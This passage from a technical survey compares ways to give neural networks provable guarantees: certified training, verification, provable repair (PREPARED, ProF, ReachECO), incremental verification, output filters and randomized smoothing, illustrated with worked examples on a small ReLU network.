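The collision-avoidance networks show how much the time limit affected these scores. With ten minutes per problem, DL2 solved none of the 47 single-specification problems and APRNN solved 5. With an hour per problem, DL2 solved 38 of the 42 problems that combined several specifications, and APRNN solved 40. Any network that meets all the specifications also meets each one separately, so the combined problems can't be easier for the same network. The extra time probably explains most of the difference, though DL2 also used larger batches on the combined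 problems. PREPARED is clearly faster on these networks, but the results on the 423 problems are weak evidence of what the other methods can eventually achieve.

### An edit voids every earlier certificate

Even a harmless repair voids the network's earlier certificates, although the properties they proved may still be true.

The small network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) satisfies N(x) ≤ −0.45 on [0.5, 1.5], because its highest output there is −0.5. Suppose its owner has a certificate for this and then repairs the network so that its output never falls below −0.8. Two repairs have the same size, 0.2:

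- Lowering the first node's incoming weight from 1 to 0.8 raises the output at x = 0.5 to −0.4, so the old property is now false.
- Raising the second node's bias from −1 to −0.8 gives outputs between −0.8 and −0.5, so the old property is still true.

The size of a repair therefore doesn't show which earlier properties still hold. The owner can protect a property by adding it to the repair's specification, as in the competition problems that combined all of a network's specifications. This is practical for a few properties but hard for thousands of certified images.

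CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the original classifier had certificates for about 7,577 of them. PREPARED's edit voided them all, and when the verifier ran again it certified 7,145 images, so at least 432 previously certified images failed recertification. Standard accuracy fell by almost the same amount, so most of the loss probably comes from images that the edited network misclassifies. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, standard accuracy fell by only 0.7 points but certified accuracy fell by 3.7, so the edit mostly left predicted labels correct while making the network less robust around those images or harder to verify.

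### Reusing the work behind an old proof

Verifying thousands of images again after every edit takes a lot of computation. Incremental verification reuses work from the old network's verification to verify the new one faster. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the branch-and-bound tree from the old proof, adapts it according to how useful each split was, and starts the new search from the adapted tree. The verifier still has to prove every branch for the new parameters, so an outdated tree can slow the search but can't produce a false proof.

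The spiked version of the small network shows why this can help. Proving that its output never exceeds 0.4 took one well-chosen split, on the node that switches at x = 0.604. If an edit raises the first node's incoming weight from 1 to 1.01, the same split immediately gives an upper bound of 0.39. A verifier that starts from scratch has to find that split again.

Bounds on individual nodes can also remain valid after an edit. If only the last layer changes, as in PREPARED's two image experiments, all the bounds on earlier layers still hold. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) gives a method for this case that recomputes only what depends on the last layer.

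Proof sharing reuses work between verification queries about one unchanged network. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), the verifier takes a box of possible values, called a template, at an intermediate layer and proves that every point in it leads to the correct label. If the bounds for a later query fall inside the template at that layer, the proof is finished, so the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

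A template depends only on the layers after it, so it stays valid when a repair changes only earlier layers, although the verifier has to compute new bounds up to the template's layer. Repairing the last layer invalidates every template but leaves the bounds on earlier layers intact.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same time to verify, and a template after layer 2 covers 80% of the questions. The verifier then skips five of the seven layers in 80% of cases, which saves 57% of the work and makes it at most 2.3 times as fast. Creating templates and comparing bounds with them reduces the gain.

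It is hard to make a template both wide and precise. A ReLU that is unstable in one question, meaning that its input sum can take either sign, is also unstable in any template that covers that question. A template for many different questions can therefore contain so many unstable ReLUs that its bounds are too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the number of ReLUs that stay stable across questions largely explained how many questions a template covered. Templates generally covered more questions in later layers, where there is less computation left to skip. They also covered more in networks from certified training than in those from standard or adversarial training.

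The main experiment with the tool FastCert used 750,000 questions per network about images in which a few pixels could take any value. An existing strategy with templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks, but slowed it by up to 14% on others. FastCert first tries templates on 200 questions per image and turns them off if they don't seem worthwhile. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy. This modest gain applies to incomplete verification of many questions about the same image. Someone renewing one certificate for each of thousands of images after a repair can share far less work between certificates.

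### Staying inside a certified region of parameters

An owner can also prepare for future edits by proving a property for a range of parameters. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* does this by replacing each weight with an interval. The proof remains valid as long as every weight stays in its interval. Wider intervals allow larger edits but loosen the output bounds, and the proof fails if the bounds become too loose.

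Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest connected region of parameters around the current network in which they can certify the specification. They project any update that leaves this region back onto it, so the guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. They report that their method prevented forgetting at least as well as other methods when networks learned new tasks. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. It notes that interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which limits the size of the certified region.

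For the small network, the old property N(x) ≤ −0.45 holds on [0.5, 1.5] whenever the first node's incoming weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second node's bias is between −1.1 and −0.8. The bias repair is inside this region, so the old property needs no new proof. The weight repair is outside it, because it sets the weight to 0.8. Projecting the weight back to 0.9 preserves the old property but undoes the repair, because the output at x = 1 is then −0.9 and the repair required at least −0.8.

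## Methods that combine the three

Many recent methods combine a loss from certified training, a check by a verifier and a linear program from repair. Readers can still classify these methods by asking the same three questions: whether the parameters change, whether the result must stay close to an existing network, and whether the specification is a condition of success. It also helps to ask which step produces the proof, because the other steps can perform poorly without invalidating the guarantee.

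### A certified-training loss on a finished network

An owner can take a finished network and continue training it with an interval loss. Take the small network N(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 1) + c, with the same interval loss as before and the same band from −0.8 to −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. Two steps of gradient descent with step size 0.2 change a and b as follows, while c stays at zero:

| Steps | a | b | Interval loss | True range | Specification |
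|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.1 | [−1, −0.5] | violated |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | [−0.8, −0.4] | met |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | [−0.6, −0.3] | violated |

The first step happens to repair the network and the second breaks it again, although the loss falls both times.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) calls plain interval training sound, in contrast to SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, but "sound" here describes only the loss. In the table, the interval loss is sound at every step, yet the network fails after the second step.

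Training of this kind changes an existing network, but it remains certified training because it accepts a result that violates the specification.

### Repair with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can supply the missing guarantee. Boetius and colleagues study a loop that many repair tools use, with different ways of correcting the network:

1. Find the best parameters that give correct outputs on all counterexamples found so far. "Best" can mean closest to the old parameters or lowest training loss.
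2. Ask a verifier for the input in P that violates the specification most.
3. Stop if there is none. Otherwise add the input to the list and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, the verifier has proved that the network meets the specification. Boetius and colleagues also prove that this repair is optimal if step 1 finds the true optimum. Every possible repair is correct on the listed counterexamples, so no repair can be better than the best network that is correct on those counterexamples. If that network also meets the whole specification, it is the best repair. If step 1 finds only a local optimum, as training usually does, the repair is only locally optimal.

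By the same reasoning, if an exact solver shows in step 1 that no permitted parameters correct all the listed points, no repair exists.

The loop may never stop, depending on which violations the verifier returns. Suppose that w₁, the incoming weight of the small network's first node, starts at 1 and is the only weight that may change. If the verifier returns x = 1, the correction sets w₁ to 0.8, which meets the specification, and the loop ends. But many verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Such a verifier could return 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.975, halving the distance to 1 each time. Each correction sets w₁ to 0.8/x, which gives 0.889, 0.842, 0.821 and so on. The weight approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, so every network in the series still violates the specification near x = 1.

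Boetius and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a linear model that has one parameter. Their results on termination are:

| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polytope | The worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | The worst one, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
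| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any of these | Any | Any violation | No |

"No" means that the loop runs forever in some cases. For a linear model, the worst input is always one of the polytope's finitely many corners, so the list of counterexamples can't grow forever. In a neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere in P and can move whenever the parameters change. The unknown case in the third row covers local robustness and the collision-avoidance properties, which are the specifications people most often want to repair.

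The theoretical weakness of early-stopping verifiers has mattered little in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared them with a verifier modified to return the worst counterexample, on 50 repairs of a digit classifier and 34 of collision-avoidance networks. The modified verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and repair with the early-stopping verifier finished sooner in most cases. On the digit classifier, an attack was about ten times faster per search than the early-stopping verifier and sometimes found worse violations. It makes sense to use attacks until they find no more violations and then call the verifier, because only the verifier can prove that none remain.

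For linear models, the theory led to a better algorithm. Only the corners matter, so a solver can impose the specification at all of them at once, without a loop. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models that predict where a database stores an item. With a strict error limit, 72% of the models met their specification afterwards, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28% presumably can't be repaired without a different kind of model.

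A loop that accepts only verified networks is provable repair, whatever method it uses to change them. This includes the earlier experiments in which SABR and STAPS corrected 50 foggy images. They used loss functions from certified training, but the training continued until the network passed verification. If time runs out first, the changed network has no guarantee.

### ProF: tighten the bounds, then solve for the last layer

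*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* introduces ProF, which avoids an open-ended loop. It repairs classifiers that treat people differently because of attributes such as gender, race or age. For each person x in a repair set, S(x) contains everyone who differs from x only in the sensitive attributes. The classifier says "yes" if its output is at least zero, and the specification requires the same answer for everyone in S(x). ProF works in two steps:

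1. It computes interval bounds on the last hidden layer over each S(x). For 200 rounds, gradient descent adjusts the hidden layers to narrow these intervals, while an ordinary loss on a few hundred training examples limits the damage to accuracy.
2. It freezes the hidden layers and looks for the smallest change to the last layer such that, for each x, either the lower bound on the output is at least zero or the upper bound is below zero.

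The choice between the two conditions makes the second step a mixed-integer program, with one switch per person.

The first step is certified fine-tuning, which, according to the paper, guarantees nothing. The guarantee comes entirely from the second step, where any solution that satisfies the constraints makes the network fair on every S(x) in the repair set, even if it isn't the smallest solution. The first step narrows the intervals, so the second step can make smaller changes to the last layer.

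ProF also uses tighter bounds in the second step. The paper's example network outputs 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are hidden values, and the output must not fall below zero. Each hidden value can reach 14, but their sum can't exceed 16. Interval bounds allow a sum of 28, which forces a total change of 0.129 in the two weights. ProF's bounds are linear functions of the input, as in linear bound propagation, so they reflect that both hidden values depend on the same input. They allow a sum of 19.6, which lowers the change to 0.098. Enforcing the requirement exactly would take a change of only 0.075.

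The main experiments covered nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with 100 people in each repair set. The table gives the average share of people for whom changing a sensitive attribute could change the answer, with GRFT, the strongest competing method, for comparison:

| Where | Before | GRFT | ProF | Status of ProF's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% | Proved |
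| Full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% | Measured |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% | Measured |

ProF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 points. When the repair covered two sensitive attributes at once, unfairness was again zero on the repair set and fell from 26.26% to 1.85% on the full datasets, while accuracy fell by 2.90 points.

The zero on the repair set is weak evidence that ProF is useful. Like PREPARED's linear program for a single region, ProF's second step always has a solution, because a network that gives everyone the same answer qualifies. The measured figures are stronger evidence, and they are good, but they are averages, and tools that search for unfair cases find more of them. In the repaired networks, four such tools found on average 5% to 16% as many cases as in the original networks. For race in a dataset on incomes, one tool still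 found 74% as many.

On the German credit data, ProF removed all measured unfairness for gender and for age, but the two repaired networks may simply approve every applicant. Both have an accuracy of 69.67%, and about 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would produce nearly the same figures. Counting how many applicants each network rejects would show whether this happened.

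ProF is provable repair, but it may not keep the whole network close to the original, because it minimises the change to the last layer only. The first step can also change the hidden layers, and only the ordinary loss on the extra training examples limits how much they change.

### Training that ends with a guarantee

Tao and Thakur also used PREPARED as the last stage of training a network that models a plume of hot rock rising through the Earth's mantle. The network predicts velocity, viscosity and density on a grid of 31 by 31 points. The specification requires that the flow conserve mass and that nothing flow across the boundary. Both physical laws are linear conditions on the predicted velocities.

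They first trained the network by ordinary gradient descent on a third of 150 simulated time steps. PREPARED then edited it to satisfy both laws on the convex hull of the training inputs, that is, on every weighted average of them. In the comparison, APRNN edited the network only at the training inputs themselves, and DL2 added the laws to the training loss as a penalty:

| Method | Relative error | Error in mass conservation | Error at the boundary | Time |
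|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss (DL2) | 1.59% | 1.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.08 | 14,674 s |
| Gradient descent only | 0.26% | 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.586 | 395 s |
| Gradient descent, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.57 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Gradient descent, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.42 × 10⁻¹² | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |
| Simulated data | – | 1.42 × 10⁻¹² | 1.74 × 10⁻¹² | – |

After the edit, the network conserves mass as precisely as the simulation that produced the data. The boundary error fell by a factor of more than two million but remains about 100,000 times that of the simulation. This might be due to rounding in the solver or to test inputs outside the convex hull, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The edit also nearly doubled the relative error, so the predictions satisfy the two laws better but are less accurate overall.

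The whole procedure is constrained training, which starts from random weights and ends with a guarantee. It isn't repair, because there was no earlier network whose behaviour anyone wanted to keep, and it isn't certified training, because gradient descent used no provable bounds. The final stage alone is provable repair, because PREPARED receives a finished network and searches for a small change to it.

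*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) belongs in the same group but uses the solver much earlier. It builds on previous work that trains linear models by constraint solving, in which a solver looks for weights that satisfy a list of conditions. It extends this to neural networks by propagating the constraints through the layers and mixing solver updates with gradient descent. The solver sets only the last layer's weights.

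On the small network, the idea would work roughly like this. For x in [0.5, 1.5], the two hidden nodes output values in [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 0.5]. The solver picks a, b and c so that the network's output stays in the band for every pair of values in these intervals. Gradient descent then adjusts the hidden layer to fit the data better. This changes the intervals, so the solver has to check or correct the last layer again.

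Goyal and colleagues' method guarantees that all possible predictions satisfy the constraint, including those on unseen data. It is slower than Tao and Thakur's two-stage procedure because it calls a solver throughout training rather than only once. But it lets the hidden layers adapt to the constraint during training, while a single edit at the end has to work with the features the network already has. Neither paper directly compares the two methods in an experiment, so it isn't clear how much this adaptation improves accuracy.

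### Repairing a controller that acts over time

A controller, such as the one in a self-driving car, repeatedly chooses actions that change its situation. A fault can appear long after the action that caused it. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second. It needs 90 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 80 metres from the obstacle, no action can prevent the crash, so a repair has to change an earlier action. The states from which no sequence of actions avoids an accident form the *losing set*.

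Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which repairs controllers that divide all states into finitely many boxes, called cells, and choose one action per cell. Gradient descent can train such a controller, and the result is a logic circuit. ReachECO repairs it as follows:

1. Starting from all permitted initial states, it computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on.
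2. If an action leads from a box to an unsafe state or into the known part of the losing set, it tries other actions there and follows their consequences.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one time step and searches for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
4. A constraint solver chooses a single action for each cell so that all corrections work together, with a preference for actions close to the original ones.
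5. ReachECO recomputes the reachable boxes from the first affected step. It stops when they are safe up to a chosen time limit. If the set of reachable states also stops growing, the guarantee has no time limit.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, which nobody has shown for the counterexample loop on ordinary networks. There are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, so ReachECO can't keep approaching a solution without reaching it, as the weight w₁ did above. However, it can end with "unknown". If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the final version of its reachability analysis can certify one, but it may miss a repair that only a more precise analysis could certify.

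In the main test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Given the exact losing set, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's actions. Fine-tuning the same controllers with a verifier in the loop took 25 seconds and changed 97%. When ReachECO was given only the collision states and used full braking as the only correction, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Fine-tuning a conventional network under the same conditions, without a verifier, never reached complete safety even in simulation. The repair also improved ordinary performance here, raising the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

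In a second test, ReachECO certified three controllers that dock a spacecraft. In the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Another controller, for a car moving in two dimensions, had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a certificate. Kresse and colleagues concede that the violation may have existed only in their overestimate of the reachable states. If so, the controller was already safe and the edit made its safety provable, as PREPARED did for the small network when that network already met its specification.

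ReachECO is a provable repair method whose specification covers whole sequences of actions. Its guarantee depends on a correct model of how the car or spacecraft moves, which a guarantee about a single pass through a network doesn't need. All the test systems have few dimensions, and the search grows quickly when the fatal action lies many steps back.

### Correcting the output instead of the network

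A simpler way to enforce a specification is to correct the network's outputs at run time, without changing its parameters. For the small network, a filter can replace every output below −0.8 with −0.8 and every output above −0.4 with −0.4, so the filtered output always stays in the band. The network doesn't need to be verified, because this guarantee would hold for any network.

The guarantee covers the network and filter together. Anyone who removes the filter has the original faulty network. Yet the line between a filter and a repair is thin, because ReLUs can express the same filter:

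−0.8 + ReLU(N(x) + 0.8) − ReLU(N(x) + 0.4).

These two extra nodes make the filter part of a larger network, and the correction becomes a repair that changes the architecture. REASSURE's patches, which also add a correction to the output, count as repair for the same reason. ReachECO stores its corrections in a circuit beside the original controller and adds them to the controller's output in the affected cells. This is more than a filter because the reachability analysis certifies the corrected controller before anyone uses it.

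A filter works only if it can detect a forbidden output when it appears. This is easy for a rule such as "advise strong right in this box", but impossible for local robustness on a new image, because a filter that could determine the correct label would make the classifier unnecessary. For controllers, Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking every action that leads directly to an unsafe state isn't enough, because the car 80 metres from the obstacle has no good action left. The filter would need the whole losing set, which can be intractable to compute.

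A patch can also satisfy its specification without achieving its purpose. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses REASSURE-style patches for "unlearning", where a person asks the owner of a network to delete their data. The patch guarantees that the network gives the deleted example a wrong label. This is provable repair of an unusual point specification, which permits every label except the old one. But Li and colleagues note that a network retrained without the example often gives much the same output on it as before. The retrained network could therefore fail the specification despite never having seen the example, while the patched network passes with all its old parameters in place. Li and colleagues prefer this criterion because an outside auditor can check it by running the network. That is a real advantage, but meeting the criterion isn't evidence that the data's influence has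 gone.

### Randomized smoothing: a certificate for another function

Randomized smoothing also does not change the parameters. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. If p is greater than one half, the new classifier gives the same label to every image within distance

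σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, not the largest change to any pixel. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is a flat plane. Moving the image a distance r straight towards it lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than the stated distance.

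With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is 0.58. This covers every change of up to 2/255 per pixel to a CIFAR-10 image, because such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. The calculation uses only the classifier's answers, so it works for networks of any size and design. But p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

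The certificate does not apply to the original classifier, which can differ greatly from the averaged one. For example, the output of the spiked version of the small network jumps to 0.396 at x = 0.604, far above the limit of −0.4. Suppose the output at each x is replaced by the average output over all inputs within 0.4 of x. The spike is so narrow that it raises this average by at most 0.0025, and the averaged output at x = 0.604 is about −0.60. The averaged function stays below −0.4 on the whole of [0.5, 1.5].

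Randomized smoothing therefore verifies a smoothed classifier that the owner builds from the original network. The certificate is useful if the owner deploys that classifier and accepts running the network many times for every prediction. The certificate does not apply to the original network, so deploying the original to save time would be a mistake.

### "From scratch", "no edit" and "edit"

Typically, certified training builds a network from scratch, verification leaves a network unchanged, and provable repair edits one. These differences concern what happens to the parameters, and they don't determine what is guaranteed.

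Starting from scratch doesn't distinguish certified training from the other methods. DeepSaDe and the geodynamics procedure also start from scratch, and they end with a guarantee, while certified training can start from a finished network. The label "no edit" fits filters and randomized smoothing, although both change the function that people end up using. The label "edit" covers both steps of ProF, but the first guarantees nothing and the second guarantees fairness for every person in the repair set.

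The last step before release is a better guide to whether a network has a guarantee. If a network must have a proof to pass that step, the guarantee holds regardless of how the network was made. The proof no longer applies to the network in use if training continues afterwards, or if the owner removes the filter or the noise.
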